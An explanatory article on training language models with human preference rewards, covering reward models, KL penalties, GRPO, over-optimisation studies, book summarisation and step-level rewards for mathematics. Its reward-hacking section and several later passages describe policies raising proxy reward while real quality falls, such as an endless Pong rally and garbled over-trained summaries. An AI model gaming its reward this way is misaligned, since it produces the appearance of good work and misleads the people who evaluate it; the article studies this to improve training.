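# Human preferences as a reward for reasoning models, and their limits on long and creative tasks

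## How human comparisons become a reward for a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring answers, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games, then on summaries. OpenAI extended it to general requests in 2022, with InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

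Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into rewards based on a program's check of the answer instead of human preferences. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and much of that training uses mathematics and code problems whose answers a program can check. No program can check a short story or a piece of advice in the same way, so developers still need human preferences for such work. The result depends on how well a single number represents what readers value.

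### Why people compare answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip showed the better behaviour. People gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons don't require annotators (people who compare, score or label outputs for training) to share a scale, such as marks out of ten, and keep it steady from week to week, because they only have to judge one clip against the other.

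Comparisons can work better than scores even without human inconsistency. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the people with a program that knew the task's true score. On the robotics tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons still worked much better than one fitted to the true scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

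Learning from comparisons also took little human effort. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. They found that the reward model learned more per clip from comparisons of longer clips, but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length the time people needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. This matters for long outputs such as a 3,000-word report, which is comparable to a very long clip.

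Comparisons are also useful for text because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. He warns that the preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### One preference pair, from annotator to weight update

Suppose someone asks a model to explain opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. The model writes two answers. Answer A defines the term and gives the example of a student who loses an hour's wages by studying. Answer B only defines it. An annotator reads both and picks A. Many interfaces offer a finer scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to A or B before training. The resulting record, called a preference pair, contains two answers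 to the same prompt and a label for the one the annotator preferred, but not the annotator's reasons.

The reward model usually starts life as a language model. Developers take off the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, and fit one that produces a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

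P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side applies the logistic function to their difference. This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives A a 69% chance of winning the comparison. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo points estimates how often one will beat the other.

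Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. For the pair above, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, with a correction to the score gap proportional to 0.31, the probability the model gave to B. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and the correction would have been proportional to 0.69 in the opposite direction. Training therefore changes the reward model most when it gave the annotator's choice a low probability.

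The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both does not change the prediction, so a score of 1.2 does not mean "good" or "bad" by itself. The comparisons also don't determine how scores for different prompts relate, because no annotator compared answers across prompts.

The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices are noisy reflections of it, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*. When a story that half of readers love and half dislike is compared with a bland one, the formula scores the two equally, as it would two bland stories. This may do little harm for an explanation of opportunity cost, but for fiction it discards an important difference between divisive and bland stories.

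The language model being trained, called the policy, learns from the reward model's scores rather than from the preference pair itself. The policy writes a new answer, called a rollout, to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

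### How closely InstructGPT's reward model matched people

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this procedure at OpenAI on requests from its customers. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs to compare. They trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Annotators preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

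The human comparisons behind this success were noisy. Annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group, whom OpenAI had not screened and who contributed no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of annotators in its training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

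The 2022 reward model predicted an annotator's choices about as well as another annotator would have. That is a good result, but the highest achievable accuracy might be above 72.6%, the rate at which annotators agreed with each other. If disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, a model that always chose the majority's answer would match a single annotator about 84% of the time. If all the disagreement came from pairs where people split evenly, the figure would be about 73%. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth. The training data could not have helped much either, because most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor to save money, so a pair that would have divided ten people looks the same in the data as one on which all ten would agree.

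### Reward, drift and the best possible policy

If the policy simply chased the score, it would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to rate highest, sensible or not. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point. The training objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the policy's own answers, divide the probability that the policy gives each one by the probability that the starting model gave it, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part. An answer that the policy now writes ten times as often as before costs it about 2.3β. The number β sets the price of drift, and the whole charge goes by the name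 of KL penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. First, the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what annotators compared, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text. Second, the penalty preserves variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. That collapse may be harmless in arithmetic, where one answer is right, but a model that writes stories needs to produce more than one.

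The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Training moves the model toward a target distribution, which it only approximates in practice. In that distribution, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), a total that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

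Suppose the starting model wrote each of the two answers about opportunity cost half the time, and that answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. With β at 1, the best policy writes A 69% of the time, which is also the predicted share of annotators who prefer A. With β at 0.1, it writes A 99.97% of the time. People's preferences are the same in both cases, but the lower β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the model almost always writes the answer that only a mild majority prefers. The starting model matters as well, because an answer that it wrote a thousand times less often than a rival needs a reward about 6.9β higher to be written equally often.

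Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, and found that the hard-to-compute total Z(x) cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), therefore trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or rollouts.

### Scoring an answer against its siblings

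During training the algorithm needs to know whether a reward of, say, 1.2 is high or low for the prompt at hand. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which trains an extra model to estimate the reward to expect. That extra model is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a good deal of memory. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped it. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to one prompt and measures each against the rest:

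advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers receive rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1, the average is 1 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 0.71. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The update makes the first answer more probable and the third less probable, while the other two affect it only through the KL penalty. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers for each question. They say the scheme suits reward models, which also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score.

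Dividing by the spread is harder to defend. Rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 0 and 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 2025 critique of the algorithm, identifies a version of this problem in mathematics, where the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. The paper proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The problem is arguably worse with a reward model, because a gap of 0.01 between two stories may be pure noise, yet it changes the policy as much as a large gap would.

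The longer an answer is, the harder it is to credit the parts that made it good. In the simplest form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. If a story with a fine ending and a dull middle gets a positive advantage, the update makes both parts more probable. With enough samples, these errors should partly average out, but a long text has many more parts to share the credit, and each rollout still yields only one reward.

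### Answers a program can check

GRPO works equally well when the rewards come from a program. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024), where a checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for any other. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy can reason at any length before putting its final answer in a marked box. A few lines of code then extract that answer and compare it with the correct one, 77. For a programming task, the checking function runs the policy's program against a set of tests.

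His contrasting example is the explanation of opportunity cost. Scoring it means judging whether it is clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and there is no single correct text to compare it with. A developer could test for the phrase "next best alternative", but a policy would soon learn to include the phrase in nonsensical answers.

Reasoning models need this second kind of reward because many requests resemble the economics question. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues collected, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Those requests predate ChatGPT and the mix has surely changed since, but people still ask for letters, plans and advice. Even where a checker exists, it checks little of the response. The primes checker gives full reward to a muddled explanation as long as it ends in 77. *DeepSeek-R1*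 (2025) reports that a model trained only on checked answers was weak at writing. Lambert reports that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF.

### Reward hacking

Both kinds of reward are stand-ins for some other quality. Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its reward without improving that quality, or while making it worse. This requires no intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores higher, and some behavior scores higher only because of errors in the reward.

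Christiano and colleagues produced an early case with the video game Pong. They fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training, when the agent played badly, and then let the agent train against it. In some runs the reward model captured the importance of not losing points but not of scoring them, so the agent learned to keep up the same rally endlessly. To remedy this, they kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved, so that people would see the new behaviour and mark it down. This works as long as people can recognise the fault.

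In a milder example from InstructGPT, the model was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this hedging. They had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters, so annotators may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The researchers did not test this explanation, but each step is plausible, and it assumes that the annotators followed their instructions.

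Rewards computed by programs are more robust, but they can still fail. In *What Broke & Why*, a record of small training runs with such rewards, Verma (2026) mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Counting correct answers exposed the problem. With preferences, the obvious check is to ask people again, but that check is weaker than it sounds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, warns about using the same annotators to supply the training labels and to grade the finished model. High marks from them show that the policy has fitted their judgements, but not that those judgements captured what anyone cared about. A policy that has learned to exploit a quirk in how the annotators choose will also earn high marks from them.

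## Summaries: from forum posts to whole books

The 2019 project had a version of this problem with summaries. Annotators gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, and the model mostly copied sentences from the source. OpenAI tried again with larger models and much closer contact with its annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report that people preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones.

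### Reddit posts

People who write long posts on the forum Reddit often add a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues gathered 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of the posts dealt with relationships.

The model first learned to imitate the posters' summaries. In each round that followed, annotators compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the researchers trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far. They then trained a policy against the reward model and used it to generate summaries for the next round. The project collected 64,832 comparisons. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once they know what the post says. The researchers answered questions in a shared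 chat room and dismissed the weakest annotators. In one check, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Annotators preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion weights to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters, won 43% of the time. A policy with 6.7 billion weights won about 70% of the time. The policies won partly because they had learned to write longer summaries within the limit, but correcting for length only lowered the larger policy's rate to about 65%. The posters' summaries were not a very strong baseline, since annotators gave the top mark of 7 to 23% of them, compared with 45% of the larger policy's.

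The larger reward model also worked on news articles, although its training comparisons all came from Reddit. It agreed with annotators about news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (66.9%). However, it was biased toward longer summaries. When annotators had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

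Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model by training a series of policies against an earlier version of it, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. People liked the summaries more at first. With further training they liked them less, even though the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually higher reward corresponded to worse summaries.

The main policies had reached a KL of 14 and 18 from their starting models, while one of the over-trained policies reached 250. In a 48-token summary, a KL of 250 makes each token about 180 times as probable, on a geometric average, as it was under the starting model. When a 28-year-old man posted that he would like to learn gymnastics, the over-trained summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" In other summaries,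 a landlord "stubbornly" put off repairing a fridge and an employee put off a replacement. Many ended by begging for help, spelled "pls halp". The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, which may be part of why the reward model scored them highly.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracing this rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, because each point on the curve needs its own set. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, learned from 90,000 of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised answers against a proxy and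 used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

They optimised with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm as InstructGPT for the latter. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

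With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold reward over the starting model, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain.

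In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found that the reward rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and they gave a simple explanation. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount ε. The reward changes in proportion to ε, because the starting model has not yet been optimised for that reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a peak. The KL divergence is zero at the starting model and cannot be negative, so it grows in proportion to ε². The reward therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers took the linear trend as a sign that, for most of their training, the changes were small enough for this argument to hold.

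Their line shows a reward model's score, however, and the gold reward does not keep rising with it. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward is d(α − β log d). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 1 at d = 1. The curve's slope is 0.5 − 0.5 log d, which reaches zero when log d = 1, so the gain peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7, a KL of about 7.4. By d = 5 it has fallen to 0.98, slightly less than at d = 1. At d ≈ 7.4, a KL of about 55, all the improvement has gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

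The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several, which is normally a reason for caution. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Less evidence supports the formula for reinforcement learning, which can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

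### Why true reward falls

Gao and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of error, one of which is noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then picking high-scoring answers raises the true reward by only half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind makes the true reward rise more slowly but can't make it fall.

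A fall must have another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mostly unfamiliar text. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any the annotators saw. The Reddit reward model's bias towards length could grow this way. In the formulas, noise mainly lowers α and unfamiliar text mainly raises β.

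Larger proxies helped mainly with the second problem. In reinforcement learning, α stayed almost the same across proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 4.5 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger policy did not need a larger proxy to keep its gold reward from falling sooner. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

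Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their experiments. When they included it, the gold reward at any given KL was no higher, so the penalty worked like stopping early on the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer still has to know where the gold reward peaks, because the penalty only sets how far along the curve the policy moves.

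Fresh labels, the remedy that Christiano and colleagues used in Pong, look more promising. Gao and colleagues worked out what retraining the reward model on them in rounds would do if α and β stayed constant and the distances simply added up. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which puts the peak k times further out and makes it k times as high. Two rounds in the worked example would give a best gain of 2.7 at d ≈ 5.4. This is a calculation and not an experiment, and it must break down for large k, but it does give a reason to keep collecting comparisons during training, as the Reddit project did.

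### How many comparisons are enough

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on four times as many new ones helped substantially. Above the threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating the amount of data to the improvement.

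Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also derived this from a simplified model in which each answer's quality is a random draw from a bell curve and the comparisons help pick out a good one. The useful KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going beyond it risks over-optimisation.

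This growth is very slow. Under the bare formula, raising the best gain by 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons, from about 65,000 to 4.2 billion for the Reddit project. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. However, they selected and reweighted finished answers and did not train a policy or use human labels.

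Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the curve Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold model. The curve fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for length changed the balance between KL and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation, so length can't be the only feature these policies exploit.

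All these curves use a model in place of human judges. Anthropic's researchers relied more directly on human judgments by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second fell below the first. Larger reward models were more robust. These results fit the gold-model results, although two reward models trained on the same annotators' choices may share mistakes that comparing their scores would not reveal.

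The gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a muddled answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. One riddle proves little, but it illustrates a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from its labels, which may themselves differ from what people want.

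### Whole books

That second gap is harder to close when the text is long. Comparing two summaries of a Reddit post takes little reading, but in Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, annotators took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. In the time they spent producing 100,000 labels on shorter tasks, they could have covered at most 2,000 books. Length was also a problem for the model, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once and the training books averaged over 100,000 words.

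Wu and colleagues therefore had the model summarise each book in stages. A program cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 for a typical book, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This left about 20 longer summaries, which the model combined in turn until one remained, usually after three rounds of combining. The same model wrote the summaries at every level. With each new piece of text, it also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, which gave it context from earlier in the story.

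Annotators could judge any of these steps without having read the book. They wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to train a reward model. Training treated each summary as a separate task with its own reward. It began with passages from the opening of a book and moved up to combined summaries once the passage summaries looked reasonable.

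The project also tested whether annotators' time was better used comparing summaries or writing more examples for the model to imitate, a test Stiennon and colleagues had not been able to afford. On single passages, training on 5,000 examples plus 5,000 comparisons did about as well as training on 10,000 examples, and 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 examples. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as examples, so they were the better use of annotators' time once the model had reached a decent standard.

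For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two annotators read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion weights, occasionally produced a good summary, with just over 5% rated 6 and just over 15% rated 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these ratings too, but they were much better on average.

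### What gets lost in the splitting

Some of the errors came from reading a passage on its own. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Summaries can also omit details that matter later. In a detective story, a detail may look trivial until the last chapter, and by then the summary of its passage has left it out. Resentment that builds through dozens of small remarks may be missing from every summary, even if it is the book's main theme.

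Annotators complained most often that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. They also found that summaries missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. Many summaries read like lists of events. Six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and all six were among the 11 with the highest average ratings, which suggests that splitting a book into sections harms summaries of stories more than summaries of non-fiction.

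The way annotators judged the upper levels made this worse. They compared a combined summary with the shorter summaries that had gone into it, without checking the book. If a passage summary had invented a marriage proposal, a combined summary that repeated it could still earn a high reward. And since no reward passed between levels, the model wasn't trained to keep a small detail because a later chapter would need it. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues would have liked annotators to check the original text where necessary, but decided against it because of the model's short context and the extra work for annotators.

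Unexpectedly, training on the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level. The last model trained at every level was worse than the one before it. Annotators agreed less often when the summaries they were given were incoherent, so labels from the upper levels were probably noisier, but Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the drop and could not rule out a bug. Repeated reinforcement learning also made the summaries less varied. At one point the model often began summaries with a name followed by "reflects", a mild case of the collapse seen in later experiments on stories. The researchers went back to starting each round from a model trained only on human examples.

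Newer language models can take in a whole novel at once, which removes one of the two reasons for splitting books into parts. The other reason remains, because people still need a long time to read a whole book. Splitting also lets them check a doubtful claim by tracing it through the summaries to the original passage. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks can be divided without losing anything important.

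Judges can also divide the work by quality instead of by passage, giving separate marks for coherence, accuracy and so on. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Studies of stories very often asked about coherence and studies of question answering about correctness, but the qualities judged varied widely between studies. This makes it hard to pool their results, or to learn from them when separate marks combine to match the verdict of someone who has read the whole text. Finding that out requires a test like the one Wu and colleagues ran on their 40 books, with people who have read every page. At more than 12 hours per reader, such a test is too slow to supply the labels for training.

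## Mathematical reasoning: human labels on steps and proofs

Mathematical solutions fall between Reddit posts and novels in how hard they are for people to judge. A solution can run to dozens of steps, but a competent reader can check them one at a time, and a program can often check the final answer. Mathematics is therefore well suited to testing whether people should judge a long text in parts or as a whole.

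### One verdict on many steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a solution that GPT-4 wrote to an easy problem. The model had to find the average test score of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. It correctly wrote the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. It then rewrote this as 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100, which is 20 too low, and arrived at 83.33 instead of 84.

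When a mistake in one step leads to a wrong final answer, a program that compares final answers marks the whole solution wrong. If other attempts at the problem succeeded, GRPO then penalises the correct steps along with the mistake. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces this credit assignment problem to the timing of the reward, which is zero at every token until the last. A step-level reward instead arrives at the end of each step.

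An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, and developers usually train it on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step, so it needs step labels, which in 2022 had to come from people.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school problems. Annotators saw a reference solution next to the model's and marked the first step that stated something false or had to be undone to reach the right answer. They produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers then used each type of reward model to help choose among 96 solutions per problem. Final answers were wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome reward model and 14.1% with the process reward model.

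Because bad reasoning can still reach the right answer, Uesato and colleagues also measured how often solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step. The rate was 4.4% with the outcome reward model and 3.5% with the process reward model, too close to tell apart given how often the raters disagreed. It was 12.4% for a policy trained only on final answers, even when an outcome reward model chose among its solutions, and 5.5% when the policy was trained on the outcome reward model's scores instead. Somewhat surprisingly, that reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this agreement may be specific to their problems, but on this evidence step labels looked like an expensive way to get a similar result.

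### 800,000 labelled steps

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They used MATH, a collection of competition-style problems with answers a program can check, and trained GPT-4 to write each step on its own line. Annotators labeled each step positive if it was correct and reasonable and made progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They labeled a step neutral if it was acceptable but did not advance the solution, or if it was ambiguous, such as being technically valid but subtly misleading.

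Annotators knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. To join the main part of the project, they had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of the screening questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

A reward model learns little from obviously bad solutions, so the researchers kept retraining the process reward model and mostly showed annotators the wrong-answer solutions that it scored highest. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a later simulation, this kind of selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

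Annotators stopped at the first negative step for two reasons. The first was to limit their work. Where no program can check the answer, annotators already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is right, so marking its location adds little work. The second was to compare step labels fairly with outcome labels. Both carry the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

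Stopping at the first mistake also spares labelers from deciding whether a later step that builds on it is correct. After its mistake about the class average, GPT-4 correctly calculated that 80 × 21 + 720 + 100 is 2,500, but the expression itself was wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that the correctness of single steps is ill-defined after an error, so it labels the whole solution up to a given point as either free of errors or not. Competition graders are stricter and give no credit for a step that relies on an earlier mistake.

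### Choosing among samples

To compare solutions, Lightman and colleagues scored each one by multiplying the process reward model's probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's ranking. The product also penalises length slightly, since thirty steps at 0.98 give only 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty, but 77.6% of the test problems were solved this way, compared with 78.2% using the product.

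Those figures come from having the process reward model choose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The outcome reward model did much worse and only slightly beat majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without a reward model. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of samples. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate as samples were added, because a bigger pool contains more wrong solutions that it rates highly. This is a small-scale case of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, and the process reward model resisted it.

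The three methods also faced questions from exams published after GPT-4's training data was gathered, with 100 samples per question:

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
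| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model scored highest on every exam, but it beat majority voting by only two to five questions on each of the three AP exams. The outcome reward model scored below majority voting on all three AP exams and had a higher total only because of its results on the AMC competitions.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, which makes the comparison less clear, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled one with small models. In place of human annotators, the large process reward model labeled the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The gap was smallest when a few step labels were compared with many outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues, who had about 10,000 step labels, saw so little difference.

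These results all concern selecting among solutions sampled from a generator whose weights stayed fixed. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. Selection can only return solutions that the model already writes sometimes, but a policy trained against the same scores can move to solutions unlike any the annotators saw.

### Why step rewards did not become the standard

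DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, which learned to reason mainly from checked answers. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists them under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons for dropping them. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek's researchers still found such models good at reranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had, and they say their own failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

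The third reason applies to any learned reward, so by itself it only explains why developers prefer a program where they have one. It matters more in mathematics because the alternative is an answer checker that a policy can hardly fool. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that process reward models bring back, at the level of steps, the vulnerability to gaming that checking answers had removed. Lightman and colleagues show the kind of error a policy could learn to exploit. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The model counted five ways for the bags to end up matching, one per colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from. The process reward model accepted the step, which looks reasonable. *VeriGate*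 (2026) likewise concludes that using process reward model scores as the main reward is problematic.

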